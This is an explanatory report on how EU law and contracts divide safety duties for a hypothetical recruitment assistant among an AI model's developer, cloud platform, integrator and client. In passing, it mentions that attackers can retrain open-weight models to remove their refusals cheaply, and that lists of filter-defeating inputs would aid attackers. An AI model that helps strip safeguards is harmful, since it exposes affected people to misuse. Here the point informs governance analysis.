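# How responsibility for AI safety is divided among model developers, integrators and clients

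## The companies in the chain and the work to be divided

Most organisations that use a large AI model get it through other firms rather than directly from the company that trained it, and the safety of the finished product depends on what each of these firms does. The developer trains the model, usually a general-purpose one, which can do many kinds of task and fit into many products. A cloud platform hosts models made by others and sells access to them. An integrator, such as a software firm or a consultancy, builds a model into a product or service, and the client uses that product in its own work. The affected person, at the end of the chain, is someone whom the product's output concerns and who usually chose none of these companies.

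In a hypothetical case, an employer in the EU pays a consultancy €600,000 to build an assistant that ranks the 40,000 job applications the employer receives each year. The assistant runs on a US developer's model, accessed through a cloud platform. Usage fees come to €40,000 a year, or €1 an application. The consultancy is the integrator, the employer is the client, and the applicants are the affected people.

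Real chains are harder to trace. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started with 36 large model companies and used news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 onwards to find links among about 9,700 organisations, many of which held several roles at once. The map shows the most links around the big developers and leaves out private deals, so it would probably not include a contract like the one between the employer and its consultancy.

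Writers on the subject use different terms, and "deployer" is the most confusing. Some use it for the integrator and others for the client. The EU AI Act defines "provider" and "deployer" as legal terms, which may not match who actually built the system.

### What each party can see and change

According to *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, in which the trade association BSA puts the software industry's case, developers know how they built a model but generally lack information about its later use. Integrators know what they changed but little about what came before or after, and clients know the facts of their own use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by the academic lawyers Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), describes this split in nearly the same terms. It adds that integrators are often smaller and less technically able than developers, yet they adapt the model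 to the settings where harm occurs.

| Party | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model, and the model's known weaknesses; customers' prompts only on some access routes | The model itself, what the model refuses to do, the conditions of access |
| Cloud platform | Traffic on its servers, as far as its own terms allow; little about the purpose | Which models it offers, what it stores, whether a request goes through |
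| Consultancy (integrator) | Its own instructions, tests and connections to the employer's data | The choice of model, the scoring instructions, what recruiters can ask for |
| Employer (client) | The vacancies, the rankings, the hiring decisions, the complaints | Who uses the assistant, whether a recruiter checks the ranking, whether to switch it off |
| Applicant (affected person) | The outcome of one application | Almost nothing, short of a complaint or a legal claim |

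### Three ways to obtain a model

The developer's role depends heavily on how the model reaches the customer. A company that buys directly sends each prompt over the internet to the developer's servers and gets the output back. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, stress how much power this leaves with the developer. Each customer depends on the developer far more than the developer depends on any one customer. The model keeps running under the developer's control however many products use it, and the service agreement typically lets the developer change or withdraw the service at will.

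On a cloud platform, the prompts go to the platform's servers instead. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells models through its Bedrock service, runs them in accounts that the models' developers cannot access, as AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains. For most models, no AWS employee reads the content either. Some recent models from the US developer Anthropic are exceptions. AWS's *Data retention* lists Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as models for which Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access. Requests to these models fail unless the customer lets AWS keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and review them, or qualifies for an exemption. Anthropic does not receive the content. AWS retains nothing when customers use Claude Opus 4.8.

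These terms can change within months. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, customers could use it on Bedrock only if they agreed to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* criticized this condition sharply. By November, AWS did the reviewing itself and shared nothing with Anthropic. How much a developer can see of its customers' use therefore depends partly on the terms it sets and negotiates, and a company that says it doesn't know how others use its model may have agreed to terms that limit what it can see.

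If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, a customer can also download them and run the model on machines of its choice. The developer then cannot see how the model is used or take it back. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which covers models of this type, says that determined attackers could retrain them to bypass their refusals, and that OpenAI could not add protections afterwards or revoke access. Companies that build on such weights may have to recreate the safeguards that OpenAI provides for its hosted models.

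### The three jobs

The work to be divided consists of misuse prevention, monitoring and incident response.

Misuse prevention means keeping people from using the system for harmful or forbidden ends. The consultancy does this when it builds the assistant to refuse a recruiter's request to drop every applicant over fifty. Monitoring means watching how the system behaves and how people use it after launch. The employer does this when it checks each month how the share of women among all applicants compares with their share in the top tenth of the ranking. Incident response means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and then correcting the fault. If the monthly comparison shows a sudden gap, the employer switches off the ranking and has recruiters reread the applications the assistant ranked low.

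Regulators already think in similar terms. Reed and colleagues found much the same cycle in UK rules for online platforms and for financial services, data protection law and the EU AI Act: identify the risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failure, then correct failures and improve the safeguards. The three jobs cover this cycle if prevention includes identifying the risks.

No party in the table can do all three jobs alone. The employer can notice a skewed ranking but cannot retrain the model. The developer can, but on the cloud route it may never see a ranking.

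### Principles for dividing the work

Proposals for allocating these jobs appeal to five considerations. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sets out four of them. The first is control, under which a party's duty to prevent harm grows with its influence over the system's design or operation. Under foreseeability, duties fall on whoever could reasonably have anticipated the harm. Under benefit, those who profit carry a matching share of the burden, as in the "polluter pays" principle. Under capability, a task goes to a party with the skill, resources and technical access to perform it. The fifth consideration is knowledge, which Reed and colleagues emphasise and pair with control, objecting to making a party answer for matters outside both. Knowledge differs from foreseeability in practice because a company that never looked for a risk does not know of it, but may still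 have been able to foresee it.

The five can point to different companies. Suppose the assistant ranks people with career breaks too low, so recruiters rarely see applications from parents returning to work. The model acquired a mild tendency to do this in training, and the consultancy made it worse with an instruction to reward "steady progression".

Control is a reason to hold the consultancy responsible first, because it wrote the instruction and chose the model. Knowledge is a reason to hold the employer responsible, because it has the rankings and the hiring records. Foreseeability is another, since Teichmann holds that an employer using AI in hiring should expect possible discrimination and check for it. For the tendency inside the model, capability points to the developer, because no other company in this chain can retrain it. Yet the developer has one of the smallest stakes in this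 use of the model, so benefit points to almost any other company. The employer saves its recruiters' time, and the consultancy has earned €600,000, as much as the developer and the cloud platform together receive in usage fees over fifteen years.

Teichmann presents the principles as working together, and they do when a duty can be split into parts. In unclear cases, Teichmann asks who controls the aspect of the model at issue and has the capability to address it. Here that test makes the consultancy responsible for the instruction, the developer for the model's tendency, and the employer for checking the results. It helps less with a loss that can't be divided as neatly, such as a job that an applicant did not get. Benefit is a fairly good guide to who should pay when a task fails, though a poor guide to who should do it.

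Companies that have to divide the work among themselves can use a rule from *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, intended mainly for developers. Under this rule, an organisation should take on a risk task if it has enough information or capability to act constructively, the opportunity to develop that capability, or substantially more to work with than others in the chain. Without the condition about opportunity, a company could avoid duties by choosing not to develop the capability to perform them. BSA asks lawmakers to fit each company's duties to its role and its access to information, but not to its opportunity to develop capability, an omission that would benefit BSA's members.

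### The accountability horizon

All these principles assume that somebody can find out who did what, which Cobbe and colleagues doubt. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with in turn. Beyond that, it may know nothing about the connections or where the data go. The consultancy is one step away from the employer, the cloud platform two and the developer three. The employer may well know the developer's name, but it is much less likely to know whether anyone tested the model on job applications, or which other services the consultancy connected to the assistant.

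One example is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's text. Several companies in a chain can each add one, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each can see only its own contribution. In the recruitment case, the employer reads a ranking shaped by the line about steady progression and by anything a company further up the chain may have added, but sees none of these instructions.

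Cobbe and colleagues say that risk management is arguably the wrong basis for governing AI of this kind. A risk assessment requires knowledge of both how a developer made the model and how people use it, and in many cases no company has enough of both. Their conclusion goes further than this argument supports. It shows that any single company's assessment will have gaps, which is a reason to make companies pool what they know. Cobbe and colleagues themselves suggest that developers could learn more by checking who their customers are and what they intend, as banks do, or by tracking the flow of data between companies. They warn, however, that technical monitoring by a developer reveals only one or two steps of the chain.

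How much pooling helps depends on why the client doesn't know about a risk. Reed and colleagues give three possible reasons: a supplier keeps the risk confidential for commercial reasons, a supplier has not noticed the risk it created, or the risk arises only when the parts are combined. Disclosure solves the first problem but not the third. The career-break fault is partly an example of the third, since the model's tendency was mild and the consultancy's instruction looked innocent. Someone has to test the assembled assistant on realistic applications to find it.

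### Companies that hold several roles

How far a company can see along the chain changes when it occupies several places in it. Cen and colleagues note that OpenAI is a research lab, supplies models to others and operates its own chatbot. In 2026 the large developers also began doing integrators' work.

In February OpenAI formed alliances with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini under which its engineers work beside the consultancies' teams at clients, according to Fortune's *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini* (2026). A similar arrangement with IBM followed in August. Engineers trained by OpenAI would join IBM's consulting services, Greiner (2026) reported in *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services*.

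The developers have also set up their own integrators. On 4 May 2026, Anthropic announced a firm for mid-sized clients with the investors Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs (*Building a new enterprise AI services company*, 2026). Anthropic's engineers help to build each client's system. The firm launched in July under the name Ode and soon bought a consultancy (Hornstein, *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*). A European counterpart with the private equity firm Hg should open by the end of 2026, with offices planned in London and Berlin, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Stanciuc (*Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*, 2026).

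OpenAI launched its version, the OpenAI Deployment Company, on 11 May. OpenAI owns a majority of the company and controls it, and reports an initial investment of more than $4 billion. It has also agreed to buy the consulting firm Tomoro, which will supply about 150 engineers and other specialists (OpenAI, 2026). The investors include Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey, and are guaranteed a minimum return of 17.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026).

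If the employer had hired a venture of this kind, people on the developer's side would have known that the model was ranking job applicants, and might have written the scoring instructions themselves. The argument that developers cannot know how customers use their models would then be much weaker. But the employer would have given up an outside opinion, because a consultancy that has invested in the developer's venture has less reason than an independent one to report the model's faults or recommend a competitor's model.

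## Working out who is the legal provider under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the legal provider, and a company can become one without writing any code. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current definitions in Article 3. A provider is a person, company or public body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays for it. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

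A company that orders a tool from a consultancy and launches it under its own name is the tool's legal provider, because the Act's definition of a provider includes those who have a system developed. Clients can easily overlook that phrase. If the company's staff also use the tool, it is the legal deployer as well and has both sets of duties.

The Act treats a model separately from the system that contains it. In the recruitment case, the US developer is normally the legal provider of the model, since the Act applies to companies outside the EU that put models on the EU market. It is harder to determine who is the legal provider of the assistant.

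### The duties of each role

Most of the relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, that make a system high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under existing EU law.

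There is an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work for a human assessment. Legal providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, though an authority can overrule them (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*). The consultancy's assistant does not qualify, even if it only prepares the recruiters' decision, because the exception never covers a listed system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their personal records is profiling.

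Under Article 16, the legal provider of a high-risk system must make sure the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Before launch, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check against those requirements. For recruitment systems, the provider does this check itself, without an outside body. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database. It must also run a quality management system and correct faults that appear later.

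Under Article 26, the legal deployer has to use the system according to the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and make sure the input data it controls suit the system's purpose. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it has to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer also has to tell its workers before using such a system on them, and tell applicants that it is being used to help make decisions about them. Providers and deployers both have some record-keeping and monitoring duties after launch.

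Compliance costs the legal provider more than the deployer, because the provider has to prove that the system meets the requirements, while a deployer that follows the instructions can largely rely on that proof.

### Three events that create a new legal provider

The provider role can pass to another company after launch. Under *Article 25*, as published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system by rebranding it, substantially modifying it, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

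The simplest way for a company to become the legal provider of a high-risk system already on the market is to put its name or trademark on it. The Act allows a contract to allocate the obligations differently in this case, so an employer could put its logo on a consultancy's finished product and agree that the consultancy keeps the duties. The provisions on modification and change of purpose do not include this exception. In those cases, a contract can still settle who does the work and who pays for it, but apparently not who is responsible to the regulator.

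A substantial modification is a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably count as substantial, which would make the retailer the legal provider.

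Smaller changes are much harder to classify, and Schnurr leaves four cases open. The retailer might use the unchanged system for all its vacancies, retrain it periodically on the past year's applications, or use the vendor's settings to adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. Or the vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. The scoring weights are the most relevant to the recruitment assistant. If recruiters could choose how strongly it rewards "steady progression", they could push parents returning to work further down the ranking without anyone changing the code or the model.

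Schnurr recommends a rule of thumb from EU product law as a starting point. A change counts as substantial if the initial risk assessment does not cover it, or if it introduces a hazard or increases the danger, so that the product needs further safeguards. A legal provider that assesses its product for many kinds of vacancy and a range of scoring weights does more work at the start, but its customers can then make those changes without becoming legal providers themselves. A narrow assessment is less work for the provider but makes customers more likely to become legal providers by accident. A client should therefore ask before buying which later changes the assessment covers.

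Assessing each change separately can also miss risks. Small updates may add up to a large change, so Schnurr suggests reassessing systems periodically. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital connects AI systems from several vendors. One system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive its alarms should be after the operation. The first vendor improves its risk scores through an update that it had planned and assessed. The alarms become less reliable because the second vendor had tested them on the old scores. Probably neither vendor has made a substantial modification, so no company becomes a new legal provider, even though the combined system is now more dangerous.

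A company can change a system's purpose without altering it technically. For example, a company might license a general-purpose chat system and build a tool on it that turns a job description and a batch of CVs into a ranked shortlist. In Schnurr's analysis, the company becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chat system a high-risk purpose.

It is less clear who the provider is if the company gives every employee a general assistant and HR staff start using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into legal providers. The think tank CERRE published this analysis in a series with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in keeping such burdens light. The worry is still reasonable, because a small firm whose recruiter summarises ten CVs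 can hardly carry out a conformity assessment of a chatbot. But under a high threshold, an employer could get most of the benefit of a ranking tool from a chatbot that no company had checked for discrimination in hiring.

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, make it even harder to identify the provider. An agent with access to a company's files might begin comparing job candidates as one step of a broader task. Nobody would have decided to use it for recruitment, but the rule on changed purposes is written as though somebody had.

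Article 25(3) has a separate rule for physical products. For example, a lift manufacturer is the legal provider of another firm's high-risk AI safety component if it sells that component with its lifts under its own name.

### What the first provider still owes

When one of the three events occurs, the first provider stops being the legal provider of that system but must still cooperate with the new provider. Article 25(2) already required it to supply necessary information and reasonable technical access, but in June 2026 Schnurr complained that nobody knew how far this duty went. The July amendment made the duty more specific by requiring the first provider, where relevant, to hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. The first provider can still protect its trade secrets.

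If the employer bought the assistant as the consultancy's product and then used it to rank staff for promotion, the employer would probably become the legal provider. The consultancy would have to let the employer run tests and, if it knew about the career-break fault, disclose it. But the consultancy might not find out about the new use. Schnurr finds no direct duty in the Act for a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider.

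The duty to cooperate does not apply if the first provider has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. One objection is that suppliers can avoid the duty by adding a sentence to their terms. A supplier could forbid use in recruitment, sell to recruiters anyway, and leave each buyer to prove the safety of a product that only the supplier understands.

The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) partly answer this objection. A supplier cannot rely on terms of service that prohibit high-risk uses if its examples, sales materials or general presentation promote them. It has to describe the limits clearly, concretely and consistently in all its materials. If its terms forbid recruitment while its website shows a ranked list of applicants, its own system counts as high-risk. The supplier then has all the duties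 in Article 16, which is much worse for it than having to cooperate with a buyer.

A supplier whose materials all exclude recruitment is in a stronger position, because it can owe nothing under Article 25(2) to customers who build recruitment tools anyway, even if it knows about them. Schnurr asks whether the supplier would also need technical safeguards to back up the exclusion, which remains unsettled.

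The draft may make exclusions more common. If a supplier presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the system as high-risk from the start. A company selling a general-purpose assistant is therefore safest if it excludes every use in Annex III, which also frees it from the duty to cooperate. Buyers of systems that were high-risk from the start would keep their right to help, because a system that is already high-risk cannot be changed into one. Buyers of narrow tools whose makers never considered high-risk uses might keep it too. Customers of general-purpose assistants, who are probably the most likely to put a product to a new use, would often have no right to help under this provision.

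The objection is therefore largely right about suppliers that consistently turn recruiters away, but wrong about those that seek their business. The guidelines leave some uncertainty because they are a draft, would not bind a court even in final form, and interpret the classification rules in Article 6 rather than the exception in Article 25(2). It is also uncertain whether a supplier exempt from the duty to cooperate would still need a written agreement with the new provider under Article 25(4), which has no matching exception.

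### When fine-tuning makes a company provider of a model

An integrator that alters a general-purpose model enough can also become the legal provider of the model itself. Integrators usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes the legal provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

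Suppose the developer used 5×10²⁵ operations to train the model behind the recruitment assistant. A third of that is about 1.7×10²⁵. The model has 200 billion (2×10¹¹) parameters, and the consultancy fine-tunes it on 100 million (10⁸) tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. The employer's 40,000 applications a year would supply that much text if they averaged 2,500 tokens each.

For many language models, the Commission accepts the approximation

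C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 reflects roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how the parameters should change. The consultancy's fine-tuning therefore takes

6 × 2×10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 1.2×10²⁰ operations.

The threshold is about 140,000 times higher. To reach it, the consultancy would have to train on about 14 trillion tokens, which would take 140,000 years to collect at the employer's current rate.

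If the developer does not disclose how much computation it used and the integrator cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3×10²⁴, nearly 28,000 times what the consultancy used. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³, about 280 times what the consultancy used. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold, but the Commission expects more companies to cross it as they use more computation to adapt models.

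A company that crosses the threshold only has to document its own changes and the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and must assess and reduce that risk in the modified model.

Computation is a convenient measure because companies can calculate it in advance, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. Removing a model's refusals may take very little computation, and OpenAI has warned that determined attackers could do this to its open models. The guidelines leave some room to deal with such a case, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the change to the model is significant. The FAQ presents the figure as the dividing line, which gives companies less reason to worry.

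Two further rules limit how far integrators can rely on the threshold. The first concerns developers outside the EU. If a US developer supplies its model outside the EU and clearly excludes any use on the EU market, an integrator that still builds it into a product for the EU becomes the model's legal provider, even without fine-tuning it. The consultancy should check the developer's terms for this exclusion before choosing a model.

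The compute threshold applies only to models, so fine-tuning a high-risk system on new data can be a substantial modification however little computation it takes. If the employer fine-tuned the consultancy's finished assistant on its own past hiring decisions, it would remain far below the threshold for the model but could still become the assistant's legal provider. When the fine-tuning runs through the developer's own service, it may be unclear who modified the model. The Commission would decide case by case and consider who controls the model's weights.

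### The recruitment assistant under two names

If the consultancy builds the assistant to order and the employer launches it under its own name, the employer is the legal provider by definition, because it has had a system developed and put it into service. None of the three events in Article 25(1) needs to happen. The consultancy could instead supply the same technology, for the same applicants, as its own branded product.

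| | Under the employer's name | As the consultancy's product |
|---|---|---|
| Legal provider of the assistant | Employer | Consultancy |
| Legal deployer | Employer | Employer |
| Conformity assessment and technical documentation | Employer | Consultancy |
| Human oversight and notice to applicants | Employer | Employer |
| Legal provider of the model | Developer | Developer |

In the first version, the employer is legally responsible for the assistant, but the consultancy knows more about how it works. The employer has to document how the assistant scores people, though the consultancy wrote the scoring instructions and ran the tests. It also has to assess the risk to parents returning to work, though it may never have seen the line about steady progression. It can do neither without the consultancy's help, so it needs to secure that help before it signs a €600,000 contract. An employer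 that asks for its own logo on the tool just to make it look better on its careers page may be taking on the most expensive duties in the chain.

If the product carries the consultancy's brand, the provider's duties fall on the consultancy, which knows most about how the assistant works and can spread the cost of the assessment if it sells the same product to other employers. The employer still has to supervise the ranking, inform applicants, and stay within the purpose and settings that the consultancy assessed. If the employer later puts its own name on the product, it becomes the legal provider unless the contract leaves the obligations with the consultancy.

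The provider is harder to identify when an assistant carries nobody's name. The consultancy supplies it for first use, which counts as putting a system into service under the Act, but the employer had it developed. The contract should therefore state whose name the assistant will go live under, and the companies should use that name on the product and in its documentation.

The cloud platform is unlikely to be a legal provider in either version. In the Commission's example of a developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository, the developer remains the model's provider. The platform's position would change if it sold its own recruitment product.

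### Dates and missing guidance

The duties start on different dates for different companies. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

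The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply to the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products under EU safety law from 2 August 2028. In December 2026, the developer can already be fined over its model, while the consultancy and the employer have another year before the high-risk duties apply to the assistant. A contract they sign now will probably still be in force when they do.

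*Article 96* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. In a footnote to its May draft, the Commission promised examples of all three events that create a new legal provider. By early December 2026 it had apparently published neither set of guidelines. The classification guidelines were also still in draft, with a final version due by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

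Companies therefore have little official help with borderline cases, such as adjusted scoring weights or a chatbot that gradually comes to be used for recruitment. They can reduce the uncertainty about later changes, because a change that the provider planned and assessed at the start is not a substantial modification. The consultancy and the employer can list the adjustments they expect to make, such as new types of vacancy or a replacement model, and test them before launch.

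## Getting the information needed from suppliers

The consultancy can test the assistant on sample applications by itself, but it cannot explain every result. For example, the assistant might return no score for a nurse who worked in an addiction clinic. A filter may have mistaken the drug names in the CV for a request about illegal drugs, but the consultancy sees only that the score is missing. It doesn't know whether the filter belongs to the developer or the cloud platform, or how often the filter blocks harmless text.

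Other facts are just as hard to discover from outside. The developer may already know that the model scores long CVs erratically, while the consultancy spends weeks finding this out. A good test result from the developer means little unless the consultancy knows whether the test included anything like a job application. Test results also go out of date. As Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), suppliers update or replace hosted models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

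Under the EU AI Act, integrators can get what they need from suppliers through the documentation that developers of general-purpose models must provide and, for high-risk systems, through a written agreement.

### The documentation that developers owe

Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, whether or not those systems are high-risk. The documentation must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the model's intended tasks, usage policy, release date, architecture and licence, the technical means of integrating it, and information about the training data.

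The annex doesn't list test results, known failures or the reliability of filters. A developer has to cover them only under the general requirement about limitations, and companies can disagree about how much it requires.

The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers a standard form for meeting the duty. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act European Commission publishes general purpose AI code of practice*, the form covers the model's architecture, training methods, data sources, computing resources and energy use, and developers must keep it for at least ten years. Some of the information is meant for authorities, which receive it only on request. The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* specifically mentions requests made to check a high-risk system that one company has built on another company's model. An authority examining the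 recruitment assistant could therefore receive information about the model that the consultancy has never seen.

### The written agreement for high-risk systems

Article 25(4) goes further, but only for high-risk systems. The legal provider of a high-risk system and each third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it must make a written agreement. Under the current text, published by the AI Act Service Desk, the agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". This duty, like the others for high-risk systems, applies to recruitment systems only from December 2027.

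Suppliers that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt. If the consultancy uses an open-source program to extract text from CVs, the program's developers owe it nothing. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, so the developer of an open model still needs an agreement. It is unclear how the two companies would come to sign one, because a company that downloads a model often has no contact with its developer beyond a standard licence.

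Under Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act, the developer of a free and open-source model with public weights does not have to give integrators the documentation that other developers must provide, unless the model poses systemic risk. A consultancy that downloads such a model to save on usage fees may therefore get less information than one that pays for access.

The Act allows the Commission's AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. Until it does, companies can borrow from a set of non-binding clauses written for public bodies that buy AI. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice publishes updated AI model contractual clauses* reports that the March 2025 version has one template for high-risk systems and another for other AI systems.

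### Direct agreements or information passed link by link

Article 25(4) does not settle what happens when a supplier has suppliers of its own. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) treats this question in the most detail and compares two designs. In the first, the legal provider makes an agreement directly with every supplier, however far up the chain. In the second, it deals only with the suppliers it already has contracts with, and each of them collects what is needed from its own suppliers.

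The wording of Article 25(4) favours direct agreements, because it mentions only the legal provider and its suppliers. But a company can't sign an agreement with a supplier it can't identify, or with one that doesn't know its product is in use. Suppose the assistant had four direct suppliers and each of those had three more. The consultancy would need sixteen agreements if it had to sign with every supplier, but four if each company signed only with its own direct suppliers. The other twelve would still be needed, but between companies that already do business with each other. Schnurr prefers this second design and finds some support for it in Recital 88, which refers to inputs that the provider itself has incorporated into the system.

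Schnurr acknowledges a weakness in passing information link by link. Article 25(4) barely covers agreements further up the chain, so whether a supplier can get an answer depends on its own contracts. A second proposal in the paper would make this weakness worse by applying Article 25(4) only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the legal provider concerning the high-risk system. If the consultancy's only contract is with the cloud platform, the platform would have to answer questions about a model it didn't train, while the developer would have no duty to the consultancy under this article.

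Article 53 partly fills this gap by requiring the developer to give integrators its documentation even without a direct contract. But as Schnurr notes, that documentation is the same for all uses, and a high-risk system may require more. Before signing, the consultancy should therefore ask the platform whether its contract with the developer entitles it to answers about known failures and test results.

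Schnurr would also exempt suppliers that clearly exclude high-risk uses, unless their conduct or the circumstances show that they knew of such a use and accepted it. Article 25(4) contains no such exception. This paper, like Schnurr's paper on evolving systems, belongs to the CERRE series that had support or input from Apple, Microsoft and other members, here including Booking.com. CERRE says these members bear no responsibility for the paper's contents. Microsoft sells access to models through its cloud, and both the contract condition and the exclusion would reduce the number of requests it has to answer.

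### Requests a supplier may refuse

On Schnurr's reading, a supplier may refuse a request that is not tied to a specific duty of the legal provider, or that asks for more than the state of the art supports. If it had to answer every request, vague ones from many customers could delay its answers to important ones. The more a component affects the risks of the finished system, the more the legal provider may ask about it.

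If the consultancy asks the developer for "all evaluation results", the developer will probably refuse. The consultancy has a much stronger case if it names the model version, asks how that version scored CVs that were identical except for a career break, and explains that it needs the answer for its risk assessment. If the developer replies that it never ran such a test, the consultancy at least knows that it has to run one.

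A rule that suppliers must provide information only on request fails when the integrator doesn't know what to ask. The consultancy, for example, cannot ask about an update it has never heard of. Schnurr therefore recommends that agreements require suppliers both to answer requests and to send some information unprompted, such as notice of changes and newly discovered weaknesses.

A right to information can also be hard to enforce against a much larger company, and the consultancy is unlikely to get special treatment for €40,000 a year in usage fees. Schnurr suggests specifying in the agreement what happens if a supplier cannot or will not provide something. The consultancy may benefit more from being able to end the contract without penalty than from being able to sue.

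### Sharing secrets through a third party

Suppliers may have good reasons to withhold details. For example, a list of inputs that defeat a filter would help attackers as well as integrators. According to Recital 88, cooperation under Article 25(4) should not compromise trade secrets or intellectual property.

Schnurr proposes matching how information is shared to how sensitive it is. Suppliers would publish general facts, such as what a component does. They would share test results and other moderately sensitive facts with the integrator under a confidentiality agreement. The most sensitive material would go to a regulator or a trusted private company, which would check it without passing it on. The parties can arrange for a private checker in their contract. Sending the information to a regulator instead of the integrator would need official guidance, because Article 25(4) describes the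 duty as owed to the legal provider.

A third party can confirm that the developer tested its model for discrimination using a sound method. This may be enough for a conformity file, but it is less helpful for fixing a product. To rewrite an instruction that penalises career breaks, the consultancy needs to know which CVs the model scores too low. The agreement should therefore require the third party to report the kinds of cases where the model fails, even if the test material stays secret.

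### Five facts for the recruitment assistant

If the assistant carries the consultancy's brand, the consultancy is its legal provider and should get at least these five facts before launch:

| What to ask for | From whom | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures when the model scores or compares people, including people with career breaks | Developer | Identifying risks to applicants |
| Results and methods of tests on CVs or similar texts, by language and group of people | Developer | Judging accuracy and deciding what to test again |
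| The exact model version in use, and notice before it changes | Cloud platform for the current version, developer for planned changes | Repeating tests before recruiters use a new version |
| What the built-in filters block, how often they err and who can adjust them | Developer for the model's refusals, cloud platform for its own filters | Finding applicants who drop out of the ranking |
| What the platform logs, for how long, and how to get copies | Cloud platform | Reconstructing a disputed ranking |

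Each request relates to a duty the consultancy will have under the Act, such as risk management, accuracy, monitoring after launch or record-keeping, so a supplier would find it hard to dismiss as speculative. If the consultancy has no contract with the developer, it should also ask the platform the questions meant for the developer. If the assistant carries the employer's name rather than the consultancy's, the employer needs the same facts.

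### Services that an agent calls at run time

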